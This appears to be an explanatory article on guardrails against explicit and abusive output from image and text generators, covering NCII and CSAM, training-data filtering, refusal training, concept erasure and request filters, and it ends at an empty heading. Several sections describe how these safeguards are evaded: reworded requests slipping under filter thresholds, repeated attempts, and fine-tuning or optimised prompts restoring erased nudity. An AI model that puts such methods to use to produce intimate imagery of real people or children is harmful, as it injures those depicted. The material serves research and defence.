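# Guardrails against explicit output from generative AI on public platforms

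## What should the guardrails stop, and where can they act?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video or audio on request. The public reaches them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, image and video apps, and social networks with a built-in generator. A guardrail is any measure, in the model or the service around it, that prevents or limits output forbidden by law or by the provider's own rules. Many guardrails target explicit content, meaning any output that shows or describes sexual acts or exposed intimate parts. The same guardrails usually handle gore too.

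Reports of abuse rose steeply after capable image generators reached the public in 2022. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *Prevention in Generative AI Services* counts about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Part of the rise came from more companies reporting, and the totals include attempts as well as finished images.

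### Five kinds of output

Lawful adult fiction covers erotic stories and sexual images about invented adults. Companies largely decide whether their services offer it. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, put erotica and gore in the same class, and the model could produce either in suitable contexts. Sexual content involving minors had its own class, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, and was banned even when the user supplied the material and only wanted it transformed.

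Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means realistic sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. It includes both real photographs and synthetic images. NCII is one form of image-based sexual abuse, a term that replaced "revenge porn", which scholars often criticised. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists at least seven competing names for synthetic NCII. These names differ in scope, so two studies of "deepfakes" may be counting different things.

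Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual material depicting a child, including synthetic material where the law covers it. Consent is irrelevant, and in most countries possession alone is a crime. Laws on drawings and other plainly fictional depictions vary by country.

Sexualised pictures without nudity are harder to classify. A picture of a real woman in a bikini she never wore shows no sexual act or exposed intimate parts, so it falls outside explicit content as defined above. It may still humiliate her and break a platform's rules. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of the chatbot built into the social network X, uses such a request as its title.

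Gore does not have to involve sexual content. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that scores text and images for 13 categories of harm, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists violence and graphic violence separately from sexual content.

### Why one nudity detector cannot sort them

A nudity detector is a classifier, a model that scores an image for exposed body parts and nothing else. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), a study of removing unwanted concepts from image generators, used a detector called NudeNet to measure its success on sexual content and a different detector, Q16, for a wider set of requests that included violence and self-harm.

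Gore requires only a second detector. The sexual categories are harder to handle because the facts that separate them are mostly not in the picture. The same realistic image of a naked woman in a sexual pose could fit any of four cases. If she is invented, it is adult fiction. If she is a real adult who asked for the picture of herself, many rules would allow it. If someone else asked for it without her agreement, it is NCII. If she is 17, it is CSAM.

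The clearest gap is in judging consent. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* examined 1,526 conversations in which Grok had complied with a request for intimate imagery. The user claimed to be the person shown in 57 of them and referred to someone else in the other 1,469. Most of the requests were therefore probably non-consensual, but even the users' words and the pictures together could not establish whether there was consent in any single case, since a user may lie about being the person shown or may have the other person's permission.

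*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) treats detecting a real, identifiable person in a synthetic image as an open problem. People disagree about how closely an image must resemble someone for that person to be identifiable, and nobody has a good measure of identifiability when the face is hidden or out of frame.

This is also why some methods that work against CSAM work poorly for images of adults. Platforms can compare an upload with digital fingerprints, called hashes, of verified abuse images. A match is enough, because such an image is never acceptable. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) points out that a comparable database of adult images is harder to assemble because image files don't record who consented. Hash matching also finds only known images. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026)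 explains that for new images, a classifier has to estimate whether the picture might be CSAM.

That estimate depends partly on age, which software can judge only roughly. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in 2014 that the best algorithm it tested was off by 4.3 years on average when guessing age from a face. Ten years later the leading entry was off by about 2.75 years on visa-style and border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Newer algorithms have smaller average errors, but the errors differ between groups of people. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that one developer had cut its error for East African faces to below 3.5 years. An error of that size is enough to confuse a 17-year-old with a 20-year-old. Unlike the people in NIST's tests, an invented figure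 has no true age, so a filter can score only how old it appears.

OpenAI's moderation model scores both text and images for sexual content, but it scores only text for sexual content involving minors.

### How a request becomes a picture or a paragraph

Most image generators of recent years are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the request. Stable Diffusion, the open model released in 2022, has three working parts, which Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. A request passes through them like this:

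1. A text encoder turns the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, so that similar requests lie close together.
2. The program fills a small grid with random numbers. The grid is a compressed stand-in for an image, and at this point it contains only noise.
3. A denoising network estimates which part of the grid is noise, given the embedding, and the program subtracts some of it. This repeats, typically for a few dozen rounds, while shapes and then details emerge.
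4. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into a full-size picture.

The same prompt with a different random start produces a different image, so a request that once produced something harmless may not do so the next time. The model can also combine concepts that appeared separately in its training data. A model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to generate CSAM even if its training data contained none, so deleting known abuse images from that data is not enough.

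When a user uploads a photograph to edit, the program may add some noise to it and then remove the noise under the new instruction, regenerate one region and leave the rest, or feed the photo to the network as a second guide alongside the text. All three methods can preserve the face and setting. Because the user supplies the likeness, the program can work without identifying the person, so blocking a list of celebrity names does nothing to protect a private individual. NCMEC describes offenders using the same method to turn ordinary pictures of real children into explicit ones.

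A chatbot writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one and adds it to the end. A story can therefore begin innocently and become explicit in its fourth paragraph. By then, the user has often read the first three on screen. Some image generators work similarly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator that OpenAI released in GPT-4o in March 2025, which builds a picture piece by piece inside the same model that handles the chat.

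### One request, six places to act

A user might upload a colleague's photograph to a hosted image service, which runs the model on the company's own computers, and ask for a nude version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, documents such a service, though OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists version 2.6.

The company's first chance to prevent the picture came long before the request, when it chose the training data. OpenAI runs classifiers over that data to reduce harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. Changing the data later means retraining the model, and *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) puts retraining Stable Diffusion at more than 150,000 hours on A100 processors, with no guarantee that it would fix every problem. Developers also have to decide what to remove. Creţu and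 colleagues tested removing images of children rather than "sexually explicit conduct", because such conduct is hard to define, which makes it hard to build an effective filter.

The next place guardrails can act is the model itself. Developers can train it further so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, a method researchers call concept erasure, or they can teach a chat model to decline requests for it.

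A request filter can check the user's text and uploaded picture before anything is generated. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives a formula for a simple version, which compares the request's embedding with those of a stored list of unsafe requests and discards the request if it is too close to any of them. OpenAI instead uses a language model to check the request against policy before it goes to the image generator. A second model, which can reason about both pictures and words, then examines the text and upload together. Checking them together is important in the colleague's case because her photograph alone is harmless.

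If the request gets through, the service can still intervene during generation. In a diffusion model, software can steer each denoising step away from an unwanted concept. In a chatbot, a monitor can score the reply as the model generates it and cut it off.

An output filter checks what the model has produced, or is producing, before the user sees it. OpenAI's monitor examines each finished image and withholds those it flags as violating policy. Stable Diffusion's release also included an output filter, a separate classifier that runs after the generator. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* documents this classifier.

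The last place guardrails can act is the account, where age checks belong, along with penalties for people who keep trying to get blocked content. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on November 16, 2026, announced new measures for ChatGPT users who seek abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported that the service shows a warning with sources of help, deletes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

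A company that hosts a model can keep its filters in place because every request and result passes through computers it controls. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. It runs on the user's own machine, where the user can delete the filter or retrain the model. For this reason, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues call content moderation "not feasible" for such models in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*.

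### Counting mistakes

Most filters compute a score and compare it with a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. Any such filter has four possible outcomes, two of them mistakes. Creţu and colleagues supply numbers for an example. They tested more than 20 ways of finding images of children in training data, and on one collection of 9,937 labelled images the most sensitive method found 93.9% of the images with a child and wrongly flagged 35.0% of the others. In round numbers:

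| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Should be flagged (child in the image) | Correct block: 1,570 | Miss: 100 |
| Should pass (no child) | Wrongful block: 2,890 | Correct pass: 5,370 |

The miss rate is the share of forbidden items that the guardrail lets through, about 6% in this test. The wrongful-block rate is the share of permitted items that it blocks, here 35%. The share of flags that were correct is a separate measure, and it was also about 35%, because images without children were so numerous that wrongful flags outnumbered correct ones.

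The method combined a vision model with a long list of keywords for the captions, and it matched keywords even inside other words, so "celebration" matched "brat". The best image-only method missed 12.1% and wrongly flagged 10.9%. The combined method missed half as many but wrongly flagged three times as many. Lowering a threshold also reduces misses while increasing wrongful flags, and adding a layer can do the same. When OpenAI (2025) replayed thousands of adversarial conversations against GPT-4o's image generator, the filters alone let through forbidden output 4.5% of the time and refused acceptable requests 5.9% of the time. Adding the chat model's own refusals cut the rate of forbidden output to 2.9% but raised the rate of wrongful refusals to 14.4%.

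A better classifier can ease the trade-off between catching abuse and flagging too many uploads. OpenAI estimated that its November 2026 CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. But overall figures may hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues noted that the same classifier's main signal caught only 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported.

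Repeated attempts also raise a user's chance of getting past the guardrails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. At a 1% chance per attempt, a user who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the service closes the account after five attempts, that chance is about 5%.

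## Can a model be trained not to produce explicit images?

Training can only partly prevent a model from producing explicit images. A developer can leave explicit images out of the training data, teach a chat model to decline requests, or edit a trained image generator to stop it from drawing a chosen concept. Each method reduces explicit output, sometimes by more than 80%, but testers have still obtained forbidden images despite each one. Related methods leave the model unchanged and steer or repair each image as the service produces it.

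### Leaving explicit images out of the training data

An image generator can produce nudity that nobody asked for, because it repeats associations in its training data. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) used neutral wording to request 100 pictures of bodies from each of 50 countries from Stable Diffusion. On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. The training data had a similar skew, with explicit images making up 90% of the 100 closest in meaning to the request for Japan, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

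The obvious remedy is to filter explicit pictures out of the training data. Training sets hold hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, far too many for people to check, so developers use a classifier to score each picture for explicitness. They drop everything above a threshold and train on the rest, and the model learns less about whatever they dropped. Wrongly removing a picture does much less harm here than wrongly blocking one in a live filter, because it is one picture among millions and no user notices. Developers can therefore set a strict threshold, provided that the wrongly removed pictures are not all of one kind.

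OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. It deliberately removed too much rather than too little, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The model trained on the filtered data drew more men and fewer women than one trained on the unfiltered data. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often, and that its classifiers might also flag women more readily. To compensate, it gave extra weight in training to the remaining images of the kinds the filter had removed most.

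Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, with a classifier that scores how likely an image is to be explicit, from 0 to 1. The company set the threshold at 0.1, which removed even images that were unlikely to be explicit. Users complained about the quality of the results, and the company continued training with the threshold at 0.98 for version 2.1, released a few weeks later.

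Even the strict version produced nudity. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 real user requests that Schramowski and colleagues had collected because similar requests had produced disturbing pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the older model's images and 417 of the newer one's, a reduction of about half. One possible reason that filtering did not remove more is that Stability AI filtered only the image network's training data and used a text encoder that had already been trained on unfiltered data.

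Developers who filter out adult nudity also need to search their training data for CSAM. LAION-5B, the collection from which Stable Diffusion's developers drew their training data, is a list of more than five billion web links with captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included more than 3,200 links to suspected CSAM, of which outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. Thiel found the links largely by comparing the images with hashes of known abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Such a search does not require people to look at every image, so later developers have little excuse for skipping it.

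### Children and adult nudity in the same model

Even if that check finds nothing, a model may still be unsafe because it can combine what it learned separately about children and about nudity. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) calls this ability compositional generalization. Thorn, a US child-protection non-profit, drew up the guidance with companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face.

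Thorn recommends that developers of open models try to avoid putting images of children and adult sexual content in the same training set. It says "de-aging" models, which make a person in a picture look younger, should train on no adult sexual content. Because generating CSAM may be a crime even for a tester, Thorn suggests a lawful alternative, which is to check separately whether a model draws adult sexual content and whether it draws realistic children. A model that does both well, and is good at combining concepts, can probably produce CSAM.

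The developer still has to choose which of the two to remove. Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children from the training data, and used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination. When the filter missed even a small percentage of the child images, some prompts produced a child in glasses after only a few more attempts than an unfiltered model needed. Even with a perfect filter, further training on pictures of children brought the concept back. Creţu and colleagues concluded that current filters give limited protection to models that stay on a company's computers and none to models that people can download. The filtering also made the models worse at drawing children for innocent purposes. A child in glasses is an ordinary sight, so the number of extra attempts may be different for CSAM, but the finding about further training does not depend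 on that number.

Removing the adult material instead would leave pictures of children in the training data, but Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all of it. Their safeguard, described below, uses what the model has learned about nudity to steer it away from nudity, so it would not work on a model that had learned nothing about it. This argument is reasonable for a company that hosts its model and controls every picture it generates, but much weaker for a downloadable model, because the user can turn off the steering without removing what the model has learned.

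### Teaching a model to refuse

An ordinary diffusion model cannot refuse a request, because it always outputs an image. A model that both processes the conversation and generates the image, as GPT-4o does, can output text instead, and developers can train it to refuse in text when a request breaks the rules.

The training starts from example requests, each paired with the reply the developer wants. A request to undress a colleague in a photograph is paired with a short refusal, and a request for a swimwear advertisement is paired with the advertisement. Each training step adjusts the model to make the wanted reply slightly more probable. In a later stage, the model typically writes several replies to the same request, people or another model grade them against the policy, and training makes the better-graded ones more probable. The harmless examples are as important as the forbidden ones,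 because without them the model may learn to refuse whenever a word like "nude" appears, even when someone asks about a painting or a shade of lipstick.

Refusal can draw on more context than data filtering can. The model processes the uploaded photograph, the instruction and the earlier conversation together, so it can decline to undress a real person and still draw a nude in the style of an old master. But refusal training only makes the forbidden reply less likely. It doesn't remove the model's ability to draw the picture, and a differently worded request may make that reply likely again. In the GPT-4o test described earlier, refusals cut forbidden output by about a third, but wrongful refusals more than doubled.

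### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Concept erasure aims to remove a model's ability to produce explicit images without the expense of training a new model. Most methods use fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that adjusts an existing model. The best-known method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. Most later papers compare their methods with it.

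ESD reverses a technique that image generators already use to follow requests closely. At each denoising step the network estimates the noise in the unfinished picture *x*. It does this twice, once with the request *c*, giving ε(*x*, *c*), and once with no request, giving ε(*x*). The difference between the two estimates is the request's influence on the picture, and the program exaggerates it by a factor α, which is greater than 1:

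guided estimate = ε(*x*) + α[ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*)]

This is called classifier-free guidance. To erase a concept *c* such as "nudity", ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy to match this target:

ε_new(*x*, *c*) ← ε_old(*x*) − η[ε_old(*x*, *c*) − ε_old(*x*)]

The minus sign is the whole idea. The network used to move towards the concept when it received the word, and it now learns to move the same distance the other way, or further if the developer sets η above 1. (Every estimate also depends on the number of the denoising step, which both formulas leave out here.)

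Suppose that, for one value in the picture's compressed grid, the original network estimates 0.2 with no request and 0.5 with "nudity". With α at 7.5, ordinary guidance turns this into 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With η at 1, ESD's target for the "nudity" estimate is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The new estimate is below 0.2 instead of above it, so when guidance exaggerates the difference, it pushes the picture away from nudity.

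ESD does not need a collection of explicit images. The copy being trained partly generates an image of the concept, and the frozen copy makes its two estimates for that unfinished image. The program then adjusts the trained copy slightly towards the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this process 1,000 times.

They also had to decide which layers of the network to change. Cross-attention layers connect the picture to the words of the request, so changing only these layers erases a concept mainly when the user names it. This suits an artist's style, but nudity often appears when the request doesn't mention it, so for nudity they changed the other layers. On the I2P requests, this reduced the number of images with exposed body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134.

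The damage to other content was easier to measure with everyday objects. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one object erased, and used an image classifier to check whether each model could still draw all ten objects. On average, the share of recognisable pictures fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object and to 63.2% for the other nine. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly but lowered the share for the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing the church mostly failed, as the model dropped details such as crosses but kept drawing the building.

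Developers have since adapted the method to newer generators, many of which use flow matching. Flow-matching models predict a velocity, the direction in which the unfinished picture should move, whereas older models predict noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD objective that reverses the concept's effect on the velocity and also suppresses the model's attention to the words that name the concept.

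### Steering each picture instead

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method that Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same arithmetic as ESD but leaves the weights alone. At each step the network makes a third estimate, ε(*x*, *u*), for a written list *u* of unwanted concepts that includes nudity, violence and blood. With *p* for the user's request, the program then uses:

guided estimate = ε(*x*) + α[ε(*x*, *p*) − ε(*x*) − γ]

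γ = μ[ε(*x*, *u*) − ε(*x*)]

The term γ is the unwanted concepts' influence, and subtracting it moves the picture away from them. The factor μ decides where to do so, separately for each value in the grid. It is 0 where ε(*x*, *p*) exceeds ε(*x*, *u*) by λ or more, so those values stay as they were. Elsewhere it is the absolute difference between the two estimates multiplied by a strength *s*, up to a maximum of 1. (The paper's printed formula has "max" where this cap requires "min", but its text describes the cap.)

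In the earlier example, suppose the user's request gives 0.5 and the unwanted list gives 0.6. At SLD's medium setting, λ is 0.01 and *s* is 1,000, so μ reaches its cap of 1 and γ is 0.4. The guided estimate becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55. Without γ, it would have been 2.45.

SLD can also wait several steps before it intervenes, so that the general composition settles first, and it can strengthen its corrections when they keep going in the same direction. Four presets combine these options. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P request and used two detectors to check them for inappropriate content. For requests in the sexual category, the detectors flagged 35% of images without SLD, 23% at the weak setting, 14% at medium, 9% at strong and 6% at maximum. Many of the images flagged at maximum were probably false alarms, since the detectors' own error rate was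 about that high. The medium setting tended to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger settings in something closer to a dress.

*Disciplined Diffusion*, from May 2026, goes further and blurs parts of the picture after the model generates it. Its program compares the request's embedding with groups of stored harmful and harmless requests. If the request looks harmful, the model still generates a picture. Before the user sees it, the program divides it into squares, alters one square at a time, and measures how much each change reduces the picture's resemblance to the harmful concepts. It then blurs the squares that contributed most to that resemblance. The user gets an altered picture and no rejection message, which reveals less to someone probing the system for its limits.

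The paper tested this against the other approaches on 931 nudity-related I2P requests, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the unprotected model. It counted how many fewer exposed body parts a detector found:

| Approach | Reduction in detected body parts |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 47.5% |
| ESD | 63.9% |
| SLD, medium setting | 44.7% |
| SLD, maximum setting | 82.6% |
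| *Disciplined Diffusion* | 96.7% |

The top score should be treated with some caution. On a different set of requests, written to evade filters, the paper reports a 99.5% reduction in one table and 92.8% in another for what appears to be the same system. When a separate safety checker checked the output, 14% to 24% of the requests still led to a harmful picture, depending on the request set and the threshold. Blurring may also hide the subject from a body-part detector more easily than from a person. The paper also describes some results as fully clothed figures, which blurring alone could not produce.

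### What remains after erasure

The counts in erasure studies are hard to compare, even when the studies test the same model on the same requests. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the full I2P set of 4,703 requests. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports 209 detections for the same model and requests. It used the same detector, NudeNet, but required a confidence of 0.75 and counted only breasts, buttocks, genitals and anuses. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) accepted anything above 0.45 and, because NudeNet raises false alarms, added a second check by a model that can interpret images. Comparisons within a single study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

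When compared in the same study, newer methods leave less explicit output than ESD. One weakness of ESD is that it erases a single keyword, and people can describe nudity in many other ways. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) replaced the keyword with 20 sets of varied requests during training and found 44% fewer nudity detections on I2P than with ordinary ESD. The same change reduced detections for ACE, a more recent method, from an already low 39 to 26.

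Chance also affects whether an erased model produces explicit images. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), which tested 200 nudity requests, found that such a model may suppress the concept from one random starting point but draw it from another. A study that generates one picture per request can therefore miss explicit images that a user might get by pressing "try again".

Erasing a concept does the most damage to harmless content that is close to it. A model draws skin and bodies with the same machinery whether or not the person is dressed, so an edit aimed at nudity can spoil ordinary portraits. Overall quality scores tend to hide this damage. *Disciplined Diffusion* scored how well pictures matched 25,000 everyday captions, and ESD reached 23.97, slightly below the unedited model's 24.56, but most everyday captions have little to do with nudity. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in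 Diffusion Unlearning* examines harmless things that tend to appear alongside the erased concept, such as a person in a plain side-on portrait, and warns that erasure can remove them too. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) found that ESD does little harm when it changes only the cross-attention layers, but that the broader version, the kind Gandikota and colleagues recommend for nudity, can significantly degrade the remaining content.

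Erased models also change after their release, because people fine-tune downloaded models to draw a particular pet, person or style. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether this innocent use undoes the erasure. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from which seven different methods had erased nudity, and taught each one to draw a certain dog from four photographs, in 200 training steps. They did this with three popular fine-tuning techniques, called DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. The table gives the share of test requests that still produced what the study counted as nudity:

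| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 70% | 81% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 52% | 60% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

These percentages overstate the amount of explicit content. The study counted a picture as a failure if the detector found exposed feet, armpits or a belly, and some of the requests were for fashion portraits or Greek goddesses. The changes from column to column are more informative, since the same rule applies throughout. Co-Erasing looked as good as any other method before the model was taught to depict a dog, but not afterwards.

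Li and colleagues propose a method called SHACE. They found that some attention heads, small units that determine which parts of the input influence one another, hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. When someone fine-tunes an erased model, those heads also drift back towards their original behaviour more readily than others. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and makes its edits elsewhere, so that later training undoes less of the erasure.

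The results support part of this explanation. In a test that erased guns, the failure rate after DreamBooth rose from 0% to 34% for a version that protected no heads, and from 0% to 6% for SHACE. But the rate was only 4% for versions that protected 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones. Choosing the stable heads, as SHACE does, made a clear difference only against requests that the testers had optimised to bring the gun back. SHACE failed on 16% of these, and the random and least-stable versions failed on around 40%.

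Video generators have the same weakness. *PROBE* (2026) examined three erasure methods on text-to-video models. In one model, the strongest method reduced detections of female breasts from 1,003 to 377, and a diagnostic procedure designed to reactivate the concept brought them back to 615. With a different method, detections of buttocks fell from 650 to 449 and then rose to 925, more than before the erasure.

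### Removed or only hidden?

Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as permanent when they published it. They argued that even someone with full access to the model could not easily get around the erasure, because it changes the model's parameters. ESD also reduced nudity in response to requests that never mentioned it, so it does more than block a word. The low figures for ResAlign and SHACE are the best recent evidence that a model can be trained not to produce explicit images.

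Later work has mostly gone against the claim. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), which Gandikota co-wrote, says that erasure might destroy the model's knowledge of a concept, or might leave the knowledge in place and train the model to steer away from it. ESD's formula is compatible with the second possibility, because it specifies what the network should predict when it receives the word "nudity", and the network can learn to steer that prediction away from nudity without losing its knowledge of the concept.

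An erased concept can return even if the model had not retained it. A model fine-tuned on explicit images may learn the subject afresh, just as the models of Creţu and colleagues could learn about children after perfect filtering. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like similar methods, offers no general guarantee against this. The dog experiment is better evidence because four photographs of a dog cannot teach a model what a naked person looks like. If nudity increases after such training, the model must have retained the concept. This is strong evidence that Co-Erasing, UCE and Forget-Me-Not hide the concept rather than remove it. It is unclear whether SHACE and ResAlign also hide it, since a concept that stays away through 200 steps of training on a dog might still return under some other kind of training.

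Developers may not want thorough removal. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* found a significant trade-off, where methods that removed a concept more completely did more damage to unrelated ones. A company that hosts its own model might reasonably accept some hidden knowledge of explicit content in return for better pictures, because its users cannot fine-tune the model. However, users may still be able to bring that content back through prompts. When Li and colleagues tested prompts optimised to restore nudity, without fine-tuning, ESD failed on 76% of them and SHACE on 14%.

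## How do filters check a request and its result?

A model can still produce some explicit images after training, so services also filter requests and results. Filters are much better than the early word lists, but a good filter with a badly chosen threshold can still miss most of what it should catch. In two tests from 2026, OpenAI's free moderation model missed about 70% of harmful requests and about 70% of sexual images, while flagging almost nothing by mistake.

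### Checking the words of a request

The simplest request filter is a word list, which blocks any request containing a banned word. It costs almost nothing to run, and the company can explain every decision. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, still recommends blocking keywords and web addresses associated with CSAM, because those terms have few innocent uses. Word lists work less well for ordinary sexual vocabulary, because "breast" also appears in recipes and cancer leaflets, and a user can describe a sexual scene without using any word on the list. Filters that look for banned words inside longer words block even more harmless text. In 1996 AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity.

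A similarity filter compares meanings instead of spellings. The operator writes a list of forbidden concepts and stores an embedding for each. When a request arrives, the program computes its embedding and applies this rule:

block request *p* if S(*p*, *c*) > τ for any concept *c* on the list

S is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The threshold is τ. (The formula printed in *Disciplined Diffusion* has the inequality the other way round, but the text describes this rule.) With invented scores and a threshold of 0.80, the filter might treat five requests like this:

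| Request | Similarity to "nudity" | Similarity to "sexual act" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beach at sunrise | 0.22 | 0.09 | Allowed |
| An explicit scene in plain words | 0.88 | 0.91 | Blocked |
| The same scene in roundabout language | 0.71 | 0.77 | Allowed, a miss |
| A life-drawing class | 0.83 | 0.52 | Blocked, wrongly |
| A breastfeeding guide | 0.78 | 0.31 | Allowed |

Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would catch the roundabout request but also block the breastfeeding guide. No threshold sorts all five correctly, because the life-drawing class scores higher than the roundabout request.

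The rule's second weakness is that someone who sees only "allowed" or "blocked" can keep adjusting a request until its score falls just under the threshold. *Disciplined Diffusion* tries to make this harder by comparing the request with groups of stored requests. A small added network, trained on labelled examples, first moves the harmful and harmless groups further apart. A disguised request may then score low against each forbidden concept but still have mostly harmful neighbours.

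Developers can train a classifier on requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, so that it predicts the label without needing a list of concepts. The harmless examples teach it to allow innocent uses of a word, as in refusal training. Its main weakness is unfamiliar language, because it has learned only from the kinds of request its developers collected.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, compared filters of these kinds. Their main subject was how filters treat dialects of English, but they first ran each filter on 2,216 harmful requests and 2,400 harmless ones in standard American English:

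| Filter | How it works | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Small trained classifier | 28.4% | 15.6% |
| LatentGuard | Similarity to listed concepts | 62.7% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Large trained classifier | 70.0% | 0.2% |

These figures do not show which method is best. The filter that missed the least also flagged the most, so much of the difference could come from where each developer set the threshold. The harmful requests also covered 14 kinds of harm, and a filter designed mainly for nudity would miss some of the others. A developer who uses OpenAI's model with its default settings on a public service will annoy very few users but let many harmful requests through.

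OpenAI reports better results for text. On its test data from September 2024, it reports a score of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.872 for sexual content involving minors, where 1 is perfect. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flags that are correct over all possible thresholds. A high score means that the model ranks requests well, but it can still perform poorly at a particular threshold.

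### Language models that read the policy

All three kinds of filter follow rules fixed in advance by the list or the training labels. A service that decides to allow artistic nudity has to rebuild the list or retrain the classifier. A language model can instead take the written policy and the request as input and judge whether the request breaks the policy.

*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, describes a filter of this type. The filter checks text and images together against each rule in the policy, then outputs a verdict and the rule that applies. To train it, Ant Group paired the same content with different policies, so that the right answer changed when a rule became narrower or gained an exception. This stops the filter from memorising that certain pictures are always forbidden.

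Working through every rule takes time, so the filter has a quick mode, a slow mode and one that switches between them. In the switching mode, the model first produces probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", and the program computes its confidence:

confidence = P(chosen label) / [P(safe) + P(unsafe)]

If "safe" gets 0.60 and "unsafe" gets 0.20, the confidence is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. That is below a cut-off of 0.90, so the model reasons through the policy before it gives a final answer. A request for a picture of a beach would probably pass at once.

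Following a changed policy is still difficult. When Ant Group altered the rules at the last moment, the slow mode classified 74.2% of cases correctly, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size. If a service used such a filter to apply a new exception for art or medicine, and its cases were as hard as Ant Group's, about a quarter of the decisions would be wrong. Google warns that its policy-reading filter, ShieldGemma 2, is highly sensitive to how the operator describes the rules.

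### Checking an uploaded photograph

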